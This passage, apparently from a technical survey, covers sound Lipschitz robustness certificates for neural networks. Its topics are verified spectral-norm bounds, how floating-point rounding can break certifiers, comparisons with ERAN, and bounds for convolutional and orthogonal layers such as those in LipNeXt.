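The MNIST network took 937,500 training steps. At 5.5 seconds per step, the sound bounds would add about 60 days to the run, compared with 30 years for the exact program. Training wouldn't need the norms of the absolute weights, so leaving them out might cut the 60 days to a month. For the CIFAR-10 network, which took about 156,000 steps with larger batches, the full computation would add 35 days.

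A program could run faster by dropping the exact bookkeeping and using plain 64-bit Gram iteration, as Delattre and colleagues did in training, but its results would then be estimates rather than sound bounds.

Computing the sound bounds once per epoch is now practical, for example to check the quick estimates during training. This would take about 46 minutes in total over the 500 epochs of the MNIST run.

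### What the proof covers

Murray proved the algorithm sound in Rocq, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. The theorem covers the whole procedure, including the backward pass, for every run that passes the runtime checks. It assumes that there is a spectral norm with nine textbook properties, such as never exceeding the Frobenius norm.

The program that computes the bounds is a separate Python implementation, and no proof connects it to the theorem. This guarantee is weaker than that of Tobler and colleagues, who verified their code itself with Dafny. The Rocq proof also has a small gap, because it covers only dot products whose terms are added from first to last. Fast matrix routines often use another order, although on paper the error limit holds for any order of addition.

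Murray discloses using the generative AI tools Claude Code and ChatGPT throughout the research. They helped develop the ideas, the Rocq proofs and the manuscript, and helped write the Python program. Murray directed the work and audited the definitions, axioms and main theorem statements. The use of AI matters little for the proofs, because Rocq checks them regardless of who wrote them, and a person can read the statements. The Python code has no such check, so it depends on testing and review.

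The close agreement with the verified program's bounds is good evidence that the code works on ordinary networks, but weaker evidence that it works on unusual weights from an untrusted supplier. Someone who needs the strongest assurance could use the fast program during development and run the exact one once on the final model.

### Verified singular values

A standard singular value decomposition also gives the spectral norm, usually to many digits, but without a proof that the result isn't slightly too low. Rump describes four ways to add that proof. The most direct one starts from an approximate decomposition of A, with matrices U and V whose columns should be perpendicular and of length 1. It then computes UᵀAV in interval arithmetic, which replaces each number by a range certain to contain the exact value. If the decomposition were perfect, the result would be diagonal, with the singular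 values on the diagonal. In practice there is a small remainder E, so

‖A‖ ≤ (largest diagonal entry + ‖E‖) / √((1 − α)(1 − β)),

where the diagonal entry is taken without its sign, and α and β limit how far U and V are from perfect. The decomposition itself needs no proof, because a poor one only makes the bound looser.

The fastest of the four turns power iteration into a sound method. It raises the power-iteration estimate of ‖A‖ by about one part in a million to get a candidate a, then tests whether a²I − AᵀA has only positive eigenvalues, where I is the identity matrix. If it does, a is at least ‖A‖. The test is a Cholesky decomposition, which factors a matrix into a triangular matrix times its transpose. With a small allowance for rounding, it succeeds only if all the eigenvalues are positive. If the test fails, the program raises a and tries again.

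| Method | Operations for an n × n matrix | Relative accuracy | Time for n = 1,000, relative to Matlab's unverified norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full decomposition with intervals | 39n³ | about 10⁻¹³ | 11.2 |
| Power iteration and Cholesky test | 4.7n³ | about 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 |

Twelve Gram products take 24n³ operations by the same count, or half that if the program uses their symmetry. The Cholesky test therefore needs less work, and an accuracy of 10⁻⁶ is more than enough for certification. The proof for Gram iteration is simpler and needs little more than the error bound for dot products and a few facts about norms. Rump's methods also rely on interval arithmetic, control of the processor's rounding mode and an error analysis of the Cholesky decomposition.

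Software for verified norms exists. Rump's methods run in INTLAB, a Matlab toolbox for interval arithmetic. *VERSOFT* (2019), a collection of routines built on INTLAB, includes one for the spectral norm of a rectangular matrix. Much of the demand comes from computer-assisted proofs about differential equations, and *Verified error bounds for the singular values of structured matrices* (2025) develops further methods for these proofs.

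Rump also gives a shortcut for matrices without negative entries. For such a matrix B and any vector x with only positive entries, ‖B‖² is at most the largest ratio between an entry of BᵀBx and the matching entry of x. A few steps of power iteration produce an x that makes this bound accurate. Murray's matrices of absolute weights have no negative entries, so this shortcut could replace the second Gram iteration for each layer.

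The Cholesky test may also help with convolutional layers, because it can take advantage of matrices that are mostly zeros. In the 32,768 × 32,768 matrix from Leino and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, each row has at most 288 non-zero entries. At 45 microseconds per entry, Murray's program would need at least 13 hours for this layer, and a single 64-bit copy of its Gram matrix would take up 8.6 gigabytes. Rump verified norms for sparse matrices with up to 15,439 rows, often taking no more than a few times as long as an unverified estimate. Verification can be much slower when a sparse matrix has a dense Gram matrix, and in the worst case it took 367 times as long as the estimate.

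## Sound constants for a network that runs in floating point

Every bound discussed so far limits how fast a network's scores change in exact arithmetic. Brau and colleagues, for example, state the Lipschitz certificate for vectors of real numbers. A deployed network rounds its calculations, so its scores can differ from the exact ones even if the Lipschitz constant is exactly right.

### Why a rounded network has no useful Lipschitz constant

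One could instead try the Lipschitz constant of the rounded network. Suppose a network with one input adds 1 in its first layer, applies ReLU, and subtracts 1 in its second layer. In exact arithmetic, it returns any input above −1 unchanged, so its Lipschitz constant is 1.

In the 32-bit format, the numbers just above 1 are 2⁻²³ (about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷) apart. An input of 2⁻²⁴ puts the first sum halfway between 1 and the next number. The computer rounds the sum down to 1, and the network returns 0. The next larger 32-bit input is only 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ away, but its sum rounds up and the network returns 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. The output changes about 17 million times as much as the input. A constant that covers this pair would make every certified radius 17 million times smaller.

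Real networks behave similarly. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) changed one pixel of an image by at most one millionth, and the network's scores fluctuated erratically. No ReLU switched between passing and blocking its input, so the fluctuations came from accumulated rounding error alone.

### Whether slack absorbs the rounding

These fluctuations are tiny, so they matter only when a certificate holds by a very small margin. Jia and Rinard looked for such cases with MIPVerify, a complete verifier, which is designed to decide every case exactly, with no slack. They dimmed a test image until MIPVerify could only just certify it as robust. They then used MIPVerify to find the allowed change that brought the network closest to an error, and randomly adjusted the resulting image by up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ per pixel until the network changed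 its prediction.

In a test of 32 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 on five implementations of the same convolution, 82 of the 320 cases produced false robustness claims. Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, produced 32 false claims in 64 cases, while matrix multiplication on the same type of graphics card produced 8.

CROWN, a verifier that overestimates how much the scores can change, did better. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones. Jia and Rinard could mislead it only with a network they built for the purpose.

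A certifier that uses a global Lipschitz bound also overestimates how much the network's output can change, usually by a lot, so the overestimate might be large enough to cover the rounding error. Murray tested this on the verified certifier and three image networks from Tobler and colleagues.

### Counterexamples to the verified certifier

The first search looked for false certificates at any radius. It started from a test image and used an attack to cross the decision boundary. It then bisected the line between the two points to find a very close pair that the rounded network assigned to different classes, even though the certified radius around one point reached the other. It then moved the certified point outwards to make the radius as large as possible. Murray stopped after 30 counterexamples per network and checked each one in exact arithmetic.

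For 32-bit networks, the radii were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. The largest is about 1/2,000 of a one-level change in one pixel's brightness. In 16-bit arithmetic, the radii ranged from about 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³, and in 64-bit arithmetic from 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

The certifier is therefore unsound for rounded networks, but certificates at such radii have no practical use. The second search used the standard radii of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141 and allowed only real images, whose pixels each take one of 256 brightness levels. For every certified test image, it ran an attack with 200 steps and 5 restarts to find another such image that was within the radius and that the network classified differently. The attack found none for any of the three networks.

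This doesn't prove that none exist, but the result is plausible. To break a certificate, the combined rounding errors at the two images must exceed the sum of two amounts: how much the margin passed the check by, and how much L · ε overestimates the true fall in the margin. The errors in ordinary 32-bit networks are far too small to do this, but the certifier never checks their size.

### Large biases that cancel

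A supplier who controls the weights can make the rounding errors much larger. Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and set the output layer's biases to subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic the two changes cancel, apart from a small change in which neurons the ReLU sets to zero. The Lipschitz bounds stay the same because they don't depend on biases.

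Near one million, 32-bit floating-point numbers are 0.0625 apart, so rounding removes most of the fine detail in the hidden layer's values. The output layer then sums products of these large values, with rounding errors proportional to their size. Subtracting the bias removes the large values but leaves the errors. The gap between the rounded and exact scores grows by about six orders of magnitude.

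The accuracy hardly changes, at 98.33% compared with 98.40%, and the certifier still certifies 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. Murray repeated the attack on the other two networks with biases of three and four million, which cost each less than two percentage points of accuracy:

| Network | Radius | Certified test images proved non-robust | Share of certified images |
|---|---|---|---|
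| MNIST | 0.3 | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 370 | 7.9% |

The true numbers may be higher, because the attack can miss counterexamples. Both images in each pair have ordinary 8-bit pixels, so restricting the inputs to 8-bit images would not exclude these pairs.

Tobler and colleagues' proof covers only networks without biases, so it does not strictly apply to these models. But extending it to cover biases would not stop the attack, because the extended proof would still assume exact arithmetic.

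### Bounding the rounding over the whole ball

Murray's remedy keeps the Lipschitz bound of the exact network and separately bounds how far rounding can move the margin. Write m for the exact margin and m̂ for the margin that the rounded network produces. The user sees m̂(x) and needs m̂(x′) to be positive for every x′ within ε of x. The argument passes from the rounded network to the exact one and back:

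m̂(x′) ≥ m(x′) − E_ball ≥ m(x) − L · ε − E_ball ≥ m̂(x) − E_centre − L · ε − E_ball.

Here E_centre limits the rounding error in the margin at x, and E_ball limits it at every point in the ball. The new check is therefore

m̂(x) > L · ε + E_centre + E_ball.

For example, a margin of 0.60 passes the old check if L · ε is 0.55. Adding two rounding allowances of 0.03 each raises the threshold to 0.61, so the prediction is no longer certified.

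To get the two allowances, the program moves forward through the network and tracks two numbers for each layer. The first, r, is an upper limit on the length of the layer's exact output. It starts at ‖x‖ + ε, and each layer multiplies it by its spectral norm and adds the length of its bias vector. The second, D, is an upper limit on the distance between the rounded and exact outputs. It starts at zero and grows by the rule

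D_new = (‖W‖ + κ · N) · D + κ · N · r + small terms for the biases and for underflow.

The first term carries the previous layer's error forward, and the second adds the layer's own rounding error. N is the spectral norm of the matrix of absolute weights. It appears because each rounding error is proportional to the product it comes from, and the errors may remain even when the products cancel. The factor κ is about (n + 1) · u for a layer with n inputs, where u is the relative error of one operation, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in 32-bit arithmetic. The last layer needs a separate version for each pair of classes, which uses the sum of the two absolute rows instead of their difference because the computer rounds the two scores independently.

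These error limits hold only if no result overflows. Before using a layer, the program checks that neither the largest product nor the sum of the absolute products, with an allowance for rounding, can exceed the format's largest number anywhere in the ball. This check uses the previous layer's D, and the current layer's D relies on the check. The argument therefore proceeds layer by layer from the input, where D is zero because the network uses the input exactly.

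The new check rejected every counterexample from both searches. It certifies nothing at the standard radii on the networks with large biases, which follows from the formula. With 128 biases of one million, r is at least 11 million, so κ · r for the last layer of the MNIST network is about 87. In exact arithmetic this network is almost the same as the original, but the check can't certify it because the network's rounding errors can be large.

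### Measuring the rounding before deployment

The limit D is based on the worst case at every layer, and the actual error is usually much smaller. Before deployment, a user can measure the error by running the network with the same weights in 64-bit arithmetic, which represents every 32-bit weight exactly. The rounding error of the hidden layers at the input x is at most the distance between the 32-bit and 64-bit outputs of the last hidden layer, plus the tiny worst-case error of the 64-bit run.

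One 64-bit run at x can replace the worst-case lengths r, although it can't measure the error at every other point in the ball. The length of a layer's output at x′ is at most its measured length at x, plus ε times the product of the norms up to that layer, plus the error of the 64-bit run. The measured length is often far below the worst case, so the formula for D gives a smaller limit for the whole ball.

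### What the allowance costs

Murray measured VRA on six networks that run in 32-bit arithmetic. The second VRA column uses the weights alone to bound the rounding errors, the third adds the measurement at x, and the fourth also uses the measured lengths:

| Network | Radius | Exact arithmetic assumed | Weights alone | Error at x measured | Lengths also measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.28% | 95.31% |
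| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 78.94% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 25.57% | 27.52% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 62.69% | 59.13% | 59.98% | 61.97% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 74.97% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 71.25% | 68.33% | 69.74% | 70.06% |

On five networks, the VRA falls by at most 3.6 percentage points, or at most 1.2 with both measurements. On CIFAR-10, it falls by more than half, and using the measurements recovers about 56% of that loss.

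The 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers as the CIFAR-10 network but loses only 0.8 points, so network size doesn't explain the CIFAR-10 loss. The main difference is that CIFAR-10 inputs are longer relative to the radius. Rounding errors grow with the length of the input, while L · ε grows with the radius. The starting length averages 10.6 for EMNIST, or 35 times the radius, and 29.2 for CIFAR-10, or 207 times the radius. On average, the rounding allowance is 8% of L · ε for EMNIST and 109% for CIFAR-10, so the CIFAR-10 check requires roughly twice the margin it would without the allowance.

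The ratio of length to radius differs by a factor of six between CIFAR-10 and EMNIST, but the relative allowance differs by a factor of 14. The first layer probably accounts for part of the remaining difference, because each of its dot products has 3,072 terms for CIFAR-10 and 784 for EMNIST. The number of terms is also a property of the task.

Widening HIGGS networks from 128 to 1,024 neurons per layer raised the loss in certified inputs from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points. With the measurements, the loss was at most 1.4 points at any width.

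On CIFAR-10, attacks show that at least 33.4% of the test images are not robust. The check in exact arithmetic certifies 46.1%, which already leaves about a fifth undecided. With the rounding allowance and both measurements, the certified share falls to 33.0%, and about a third are undecided.

Each certification takes 2 to 8 milliseconds on a laptop with the weights alone, and 5 to 16 with both measurements.

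### Other precisions

In 64-bit arithmetic, the sound check certifies the same test inputs as the check that ignores rounding. A user who can run the deployed network in 64-bit arithmetic can therefore avoid the loss of certified inputs on CIFAR-10.

The method fails in 16-bit arithmetic. The relative error u is 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, so n · u is 1.5 for the first CIFAR-10 layer. The program rejects any network with a layer where n · u is 1 or more, because the bounds would be useless, and it certifies no inputs for the remaining networks. The analysis assumes that the computer rounds every partial sum to 16 bits. Some accelerators add 16-bit products in 32-bit arithmetic, which causes much smaller errors, but Murray leaves this case to future work.

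### Comparison with ERAN

ERAN, from ETH Zürich, also accounts for rounding in the network. Murray knows of no other public verifier that does so for networks of this size. Its GPUPoly component carries ranges through the network on a graphics card. The table compares its VRA with that of Murray's method, using both measurements:

| Network | Murray, 32-bit | GPUPoly, exact arithmetic assumed | GPUPoly, 32-bit rounding partly counted | GPUPoly, 32-bit version as released |
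|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% | 90.46% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% | 0.02% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.01% | 74.46% | 52.13% | 0.00% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 70.06% | 54.54% | 0.69% | 0.00% |

The released 32-bit version of GPUPoly does its analysis in 32-bit arithmetic, which loses almost every certificate on four of the five networks. Murray therefore built a modified version that analyses in 64-bit arithmetic and adds the 32-bit rounding error of each multiplication. This version doesn't fully count the errors from additions or from rounding the input, so it isn't a sound 32-bit verifier, and its results are too favourable to GPUPoly.

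GPUPoly also had an easier task, because Murray had it certify a box that fits inside the ball and so contains fewer images. Murray used a box because GPUPoly limits the change to each pixel instead of the Euclidean length of the whole change. On MNIST, each pixel could change by at most 0.0107.

However, the choice of networks favours Murray's method. All of them were trained with GloRo, which rewards a small product bound and does nothing specific for GPUPoly's ranges. The comparison is therefore good evidence about GloRo-trained networks, but it doesn't show which tool would do better on networks trained another way.

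The share of VRA that each tool loses to rounding is more informative than its absolute VRA, because it compares the tool with itself. On CIFAR-10, GPUPoly starts with the higher VRA but loses more than nine tenths of it, while Murray's Lipschitz method loses less than a quarter. Murray attributes this difference to where the errors enter. The Lipschitz method subtracts a single allowance from the margin, whereas GPUPoly widens its ranges at every product, and these additions compound through the network's depth and width.

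GPUPoly took 92 to 547 milliseconds per input on a data-centre graphics card. Murray's method with both measurements was 11 to 26 times faster on a laptop, even when the time to compute the spectral norms was included and averaged over the test set.

### Rounding in the certifier itself

The certifier's own arithmetic can also produce a radius that is too large. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, studied this with linear classifiers, where the exact distance to the decision boundary is |w · x + b| / ‖w‖. They moved an input towards the boundary by the computed radius, then searched many neighbouring floating-point values for one that changed the prediction.

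The attack's success rate depends on how one measures the length of the change. When ordinary floating-point code computed the length, the attack succeeded on about 50% of random linear classifiers. That computed length can be too low, so some of these changes may lie outside the radius. When Jin and colleagues required a guaranteed upper bound on the length to be within the radius, the rate fell to about 5%. On MNIST, the highest rates for linear classifiers were 23.24% with the computed length and 0.16% with the upper bound.

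For neural networks, they used only the weaker test. They found an adversarial example, then tested whether a verifier would certify a radius equal to the example's computed distance. A verifier based on mixed-integer programming wrongly did so in 1,531 of 9,671 cases on a normally trained network. The attack shows that the software's results contradict each other, but not that each adversarial example truly lies within the certified radius.

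Neither subtracting a small constant from every radius nor reducing every radius by a small proportion is sound in general. In one extreme linear classifier that Jin and colleagues built, the computed radius was wrong by as much as about 1,000. A small proportional reduction would have covered that error, because the radius was above 10¹⁶, but it can fail when w · x and b nearly cancel and leave a result that is mostly rounding error.

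Jin and colleagues recommend interval arithmetic, which reduced the attack success rate on random linear classifiers to zero. Tobler and colleagues solve the same problem with exact fractions, and Murray solves it by tracking rounding errors.

### Networks that detect the machine they run on

The remaining assumption is that the deployed machine rounds as modeled in the analysis. The result of floating-point addition depends on the order of the terms. In 32-bit floating point, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, because the first sum rounds back to 16,777,216. Subtracting the large numbers first gives 1. A supplier could use such a sum to build a neuron that stays off on the test machine and turns on in deployment.

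In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order or precision of the machine's operations and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks misled every verifier the researchers tested. They distinguish theoretical soundness, which covers the network's exact output, from practical soundness, which covers the output the deployed machine produces, even if it varies from run to run. They argue that practical soundness takes much more computation.

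Murray's bound covers part of this problem. On paper, its error limit for a dot product holds for any order of addition, so a neuron whose output depends on the order would increase the rounding allowance. The large numbers such a neuron needs would probably make certification impossible, as they did in the networks with large biases. The guarantee does not cover machines with lower precision than the analysis assumes, or fused operations and specialized hardware routines that round differently.

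Common software can break the assumptions. Murray found that TensorFlow replaces the smallest 32-bit and 64-bit numbers with zero and offers no supported way to turn this off. The experiments therefore used a simple NumPy program that rounds each operation in the standard way. Murray also derived larger error terms that cover TensorFlow's behaviour. These hardly change the bound in 32-bit arithmetic, but the Rocq proof doesn't include them yet.

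## Networks trained with an upper bound or a fixed constant

The verified programs are too slow to run at every training step, but a training loop can compute a fast upper bound in ordinary floating-point arithmetic instead of an estimate from below. Alternatively, the network can consist of layers whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1 for any parameter values. In exact arithmetic, both approaches can be sound throughout training.

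### The norm of a convolution

A convolutional layer slides a k × k window over an image and multiplies the values in each window by the same matrix R. R is the layer's kernel (its weights) reshaped to have one row per output channel. The norm of R is quick to compute, and Delattre and colleagues describe a well-known 2018 method that uses it in place of the layer's norm.

The two norms differ because the windows overlap. Suppose a single-channel layer has a 3 × 3 kernel of ones. R is then a row of nine ones, with norm 3. If every pixel of the image is 1, every output away from the edges is 9, so on a large image the layer stretches the input by a factor of almost 9.

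*Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (2024) points out that R is a submatrix of the layer's full matrix, so its norm never exceeds the layer's norm. Using the norm of R in a certificate can therefore only inflate the radius.

Multiplying it by k, the square root of the kernel's area, makes it sound. Each input value appears in at most k² windows, so the squared lengths of all the windows add up to at most k² · ‖x‖². The output at each position is R times its window, so

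‖output‖² ≤ ‖R‖² · k² · ‖x‖²,

and the layer's norm is at most k · ‖R‖. This holds for any padding that adds zeros or wraps the image round. The result can be up to k times too high, which for 20 layers with 3 × 3 kernels could multiply to 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion.

### An upper bound from the Fourier transform

Delattre and colleagues' 2023 method is much tighter. It assumes circular padding, in which a window that runs off one edge of the image continues at the opposite edge. The layer then turns a wave pattern into a wave of the same frequency, changing only its strength and how it is spread across the channels. An n × n image has n² frequencies, and a small matrix describes this change for each one, with one row per output channel and one column per input channel. The layer's norm is the largest norm among these matrices.

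The method computes all the small matrices with a fast Fourier transform, runs Gram iteration on them in parallel, and returns the largest result. For the 32,768 × 32,768 matrix in Leino and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, this gives 1,024 matrices of size 32 × 32. Together they have about a million entries instead of a billion, and each Gram iteration takes about a million times fewer multiplications.

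Delattre and colleagues tested the method on the 20 convolutional layers of ResNet-18, a standard image network. Five Gram iterations took 1 to 2.4 milliseconds per layer, while 100 power iterations took between 40 milliseconds and 1.1 seconds. The two results differed by at most 0.7%.

The gradient of the Gram bound also reduces the stretch along every singular direction, with the most weight on the largest, whereas the gradient from power iteration reduces it only along the direction being tracked. For diag(1, 0.9) and three Gram iterations, the second direction gets 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%, of the weight of the first. A direction is therefore penalized even before it becomes the largest.

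### Whether the bound holds for zero padding

Most convolutional networks pad the image with zeros instead of wrapping it round, so a bound computed for circular padding can be too low for them. For example, on a row of three pixels, a layer that subtracts from each pixel its left neighbour has a norm of √3 (about 1.732) with circular padding, but about 1.802 with zero padding.

This also happens in a real network. For one layer of ResNet-18, the circular bound is 4.39, while the power-iteration estimate for zero padding is 4.41. Since power iteration doesn't overestimate, 4.39 is not an upper bound for the zero-padded layer.

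The circular norm is the layer's largest response over only n² evenly spaced frequencies, and a larger response may lie between them. *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* proves that the zero-padded norm is at most the largest response over all frequencies, which is 2 in the three-pixel example.

A simple remedy is to compute the circular norm for a slightly larger image. *Depthwise Separable Convolutions Allow for Fast and Memory-Efficient Spectral Normalization* (2021) adds enough zeros at the edge that a window wrapping round from the original image reaches only zeros. Cropping the result then gives the same output as zero padding. Adding zeros doesn't change a vector's length and cropping cannot increase it, so the circular norm for the larger image is a sound bound. In the example, this bound is 2 for a row of four pixels. The paper states the result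 for one channel, but the argument also works for several. For a 3 × 3 kernel and a 32 × 32 image, one extra row and column are enough, which increases the number of frequencies by 6%.

Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024), in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*, instead multiply the circular bound by

(1 / (1 − α))^(1/2ᵗ), with α = 2ᵗ · ⌊k/2⌋ / n,

where t is one more than the number of Gram iterations and ⌊k/2⌋ is k/2 rounded down. For a 3 × 3 kernel, a 32 × 32 image and three iterations, the factor is 1.04.

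However, the published α seems to be half of what the proof requires. The proof applies a lemma in which α is twice the degree of a polynomial, divided by n, and the proof gives that degree as 2ᵗ · ⌊k/2⌋. A companion theorem uses the same α to bound the norm for a large image from a smaller grid of frequencies, but a small example contradicts it. The kernel with rows (4, −2, 4), (−2, 1, −2) and (4, −2, 4) has a norm of 25 on a 32 × 32 image with circular padding, but the theorem gives a bound of 15.6 from a 3 × 3 grid. With α doubled, the factor for zero padding is 1.09 after two iterations, and the formula doesn't allow a third iteration at this image size.

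The same work has another bound for zero padding that needs no factor. The method repeatedly convolves the kernel with itself, which plays the role of the Gram product, and then sums absolute weights. On random kernels with up to 32 channels, Delattre and colleagues found this the most accurate of the methods they compared, while 100 power iterations gave values below the true norm.

### Training with the upper bound

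In 2023, Delattre and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on every convolutional layer whose norm exceeded 1. They tried several ways of computing the norm:

| Method for the norm | Direction of error | Seconds per epoch | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | – | 11.4 | 93.32% |
| Fourier transform and Gram iteration | Too high | 31.9 | 93.48% |
| Power iteration on four reshaped kernels | Either | 38.4 | 93.29% |
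| Power iteration on the layer | Too low | 95.0 | 93.27% |
| Fourier transform and full decomposition | None | 6,750 | Not finished |

The second and last rows assume circular padding, and all the figures ignore rounding. Computing the upper bound on the layer took a third as long as power iteration. On ImageNet, where the network takes much more computation, the penalty increased the time per epoch by only 5%, from 746 to 782 seconds. Speed is therefore not a reason to prefer power iteration for convolutional layers like these.

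The experiment resolves the question of speed, but it didn't measure VRA, and a product of norms near 1 does not guarantee large margins. A fast upper bound could also replace power iteration in the GloRo loss without any other change to the method.

The Fourier transform could also speed up the calculation after training. At the rate of Murray's program, a million entries would take about a minute, while the full matrix of Leino and colleagues' layer would take at least 13 hours. Someone would first have to extend the program and its proof to cover complex numbers and the rounding in the Fourier transform.

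### Layers with a constant of at most 1

A training method can cap the norm instead of measuring and penalizing it. The optimizer adjusts an unrestricted matrix θ, and the layer uses W = Φ(θ), where Φ returns only matrices with norm at most 1. With such layers and activations like ReLU or MinMax, the product bound for the whole network is 1.

Rescaling the scores doesn't change any radius, so fixing the constant at 1 need not make the certificates smaller. It does affect training, however. In an experiment in *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026), a network with a constant of 1 was much less accurate than one with a constant of 32. The standard loss rewards confident predictions, and a network whose scores change slowly cannot make confident predictions on both sides of a narrow gap between classes. Many training methods therefore divide the scores by a small "temperature" inside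 the loss, which has the same effect as allowing a larger constant.

Almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) divide each column of θ by a number computed from the Gram matrix θᵀθ. That number is the square root of the sum of the absolute values in the matching row. For the matrix θ with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1):

1. The Gram matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2).
2. The row sums are 2 and 3.
3. Dividing the columns of θ by √2 and √3 gives W with rows (0.707, 0.577) and (0, 0.577).

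The singular values of θ are 1.618 and 0.618, and those of W are 1 and 0.408. The norm of W cannot exceed 1 for any θ. Because 2|xᵢxⱼ| ≤ xᵢ² + xⱼ² for every pair of coordinates, ‖θx‖² is at most the sum over i of the i-th row sum times xᵢ². Dividing by the square roots of the row sums turns this sum into the squared length of the layer's input.

In larger matrices, entries with opposite signs can cancel in the norm but not in the row sums, so the norm of W can be far below 1 (about 0.39 for a random 1,000 × 1,000 matrix). Delattre and colleagues narrowed this gap in 2024 by taking the row sums from a later Gram iterate. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.141, this raised the VRA of a medium-sized network from 63.7% to 64.6%.

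The Cayley map produces an orthogonal matrix, which leaves the length of every vector unchanged. It first forms the skew-symmetric matrix A = θ − θᵀ, whose transpose is −A, and then computes

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

For the same θ, A has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Then I − A has rows (1, −1) and (1, 1), and the inverse of I + A is half of I − A. Their product W has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). This is a rotation by 90 degrees, so both singular values are 1.

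If the top right entry of A is a, the result is a rotation by twice the arctangent of a, so no finite a gives 180 degrees. Luo and colleagues note that the map cannot produce any orthogonal matrix with an eigenvalue of −1, which rules out the 180-degree rotation and all mirror reflections.

The second singular value matters because signals shrink along weak directions. If many layers of a network have a second singular value of 0.408, its true Lipschitz constant may be far below 1 while its product bound stays near 1, so the slack is large. A product of orthogonal matrices has a norm of exactly 1, so it adds no slack.

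### What happens when the computation stops early

Brau and colleagues list about ten of these constructions. They fall short of a constant of exactly 1 for different reasons, and stopping early does not always make the certificate false:

| Construction | How it obtains a norm of at most 1 | Effect of stopping early |
|---|---|---|
| AOL, SLL | Row sums of a Gram matrix | None, the formula is exact |
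| Cayley, Cholesky, BRO | Matrix inverse or factorization | None, the formula is exact |
| LOT | Inverse square root of a matrix | Depends on how the program computes the root |
| BCOP | Repeated orthogonalization steps | Norm stays at or below 1 after a suitable start |
| SOC | Truncated exponential series | Norm can be above or below 1 |
| Spectral normalization, CPL | Division by a power-iteration estimate | Norm can be above 1 |

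BCOP uses Björck's method, which replaces each singular value s with s(3 − s²)/2 at every step. Over four steps, a value of 0.5 rises to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. For any s between 0 and 2, the result has an absolute value of at most 1, so a matrix that starts with a norm of at most 2 has a norm of at most 1 after one step, even if it is still far from orthogonal. But an ordinary gradient step after the last orthogonalization can raise the norm above 1 again.

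SOC uses the exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix A, and the full series exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + … is orthogonal. If exp(A) rotates by an angle φ, stopping after the squared term gives a norm of √(1 + φ⁴/4), which is above 1. Adding the cubed term brings the norm slightly below 1 for small angles.

Power iteration errors can have a larger effect in a CPL layer than in an ordinary one, because CPL subtracts from its input a term divided by the square of the estimated norm. If the estimate is 1% too low, the layer's Lipschitz constant can be as high as 1.04, exceeding 1 by about four times as much as with plain spectral normalization.

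### LipNeXt

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes the largest networks of this kind, with one and two billion parameters. Most earlier certified networks of this type had at most 32 million. LipNeXt has no function Φ. Its weight matrices start orthogonal, and each training step multiplies them by another orthogonal matrix.

The step works as follows. The optimizer turns the gradient into a small skew-symmetric matrix Δ and replaces the weight matrix X by X · exp(Δ). Since exp(Δ) is orthogonal, so is the product. Computing the full exponential takes too long, so the program uses a short series whose length depends on the Frobenius norm of Δ:

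- below 0.05, it stops after the squared term
- from 0.05 to 0.25, it stops after the cubed term
- from 0.25 to 1, it stops after the fourth power
- from 1 upwards, it computes the full exponential.

Each update needs at most five extra matrix multiplications. At the end of each epoch, the program computes the singular value decomposition X = UΣVᵀ and replaces X with UVᵀ, the nearest orthogonal matrix.

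The truncation errors are tiny in exact arithmetic. Only the shortest series can push the norm above 1, by about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per step at its limit of 0.05. A thousand such steps would make the norm at most 0.02% too high, and the reset at the end of the epoch would remove the excess.

The method works only for square matrices, and Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent for convolution kernels. LipNeXt therefore moves information between pixels by shifting some channels one pixel to the side. A shift only rearranges values, so it preserves length. Hu and colleagues prove that, with circular padding, the only single-channel convolutions that preserve length are shifts, with or without a change of sign.

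Each block of the network applies an orthogonal matrix R, a shift, the transpose Rᵀ, and a second orthogonal matrix M. The activation then takes the absolute value of some channels, and this step also has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

### What a check of the final weights would have to establish

LipNeXt's certificates use a constant of 1, which is right only if the finished matrices are still orthogonal. This is worth checking because the published pseudocode omits the step that makes Δ skew-symmetric, although the formula in the text includes it, so the guarantee depends on whether the code performs that step. Hu and colleagues also train in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about two to three significant decimal digits. Brau and colleagues object that whether the constant is valid then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline, not just the certification step.

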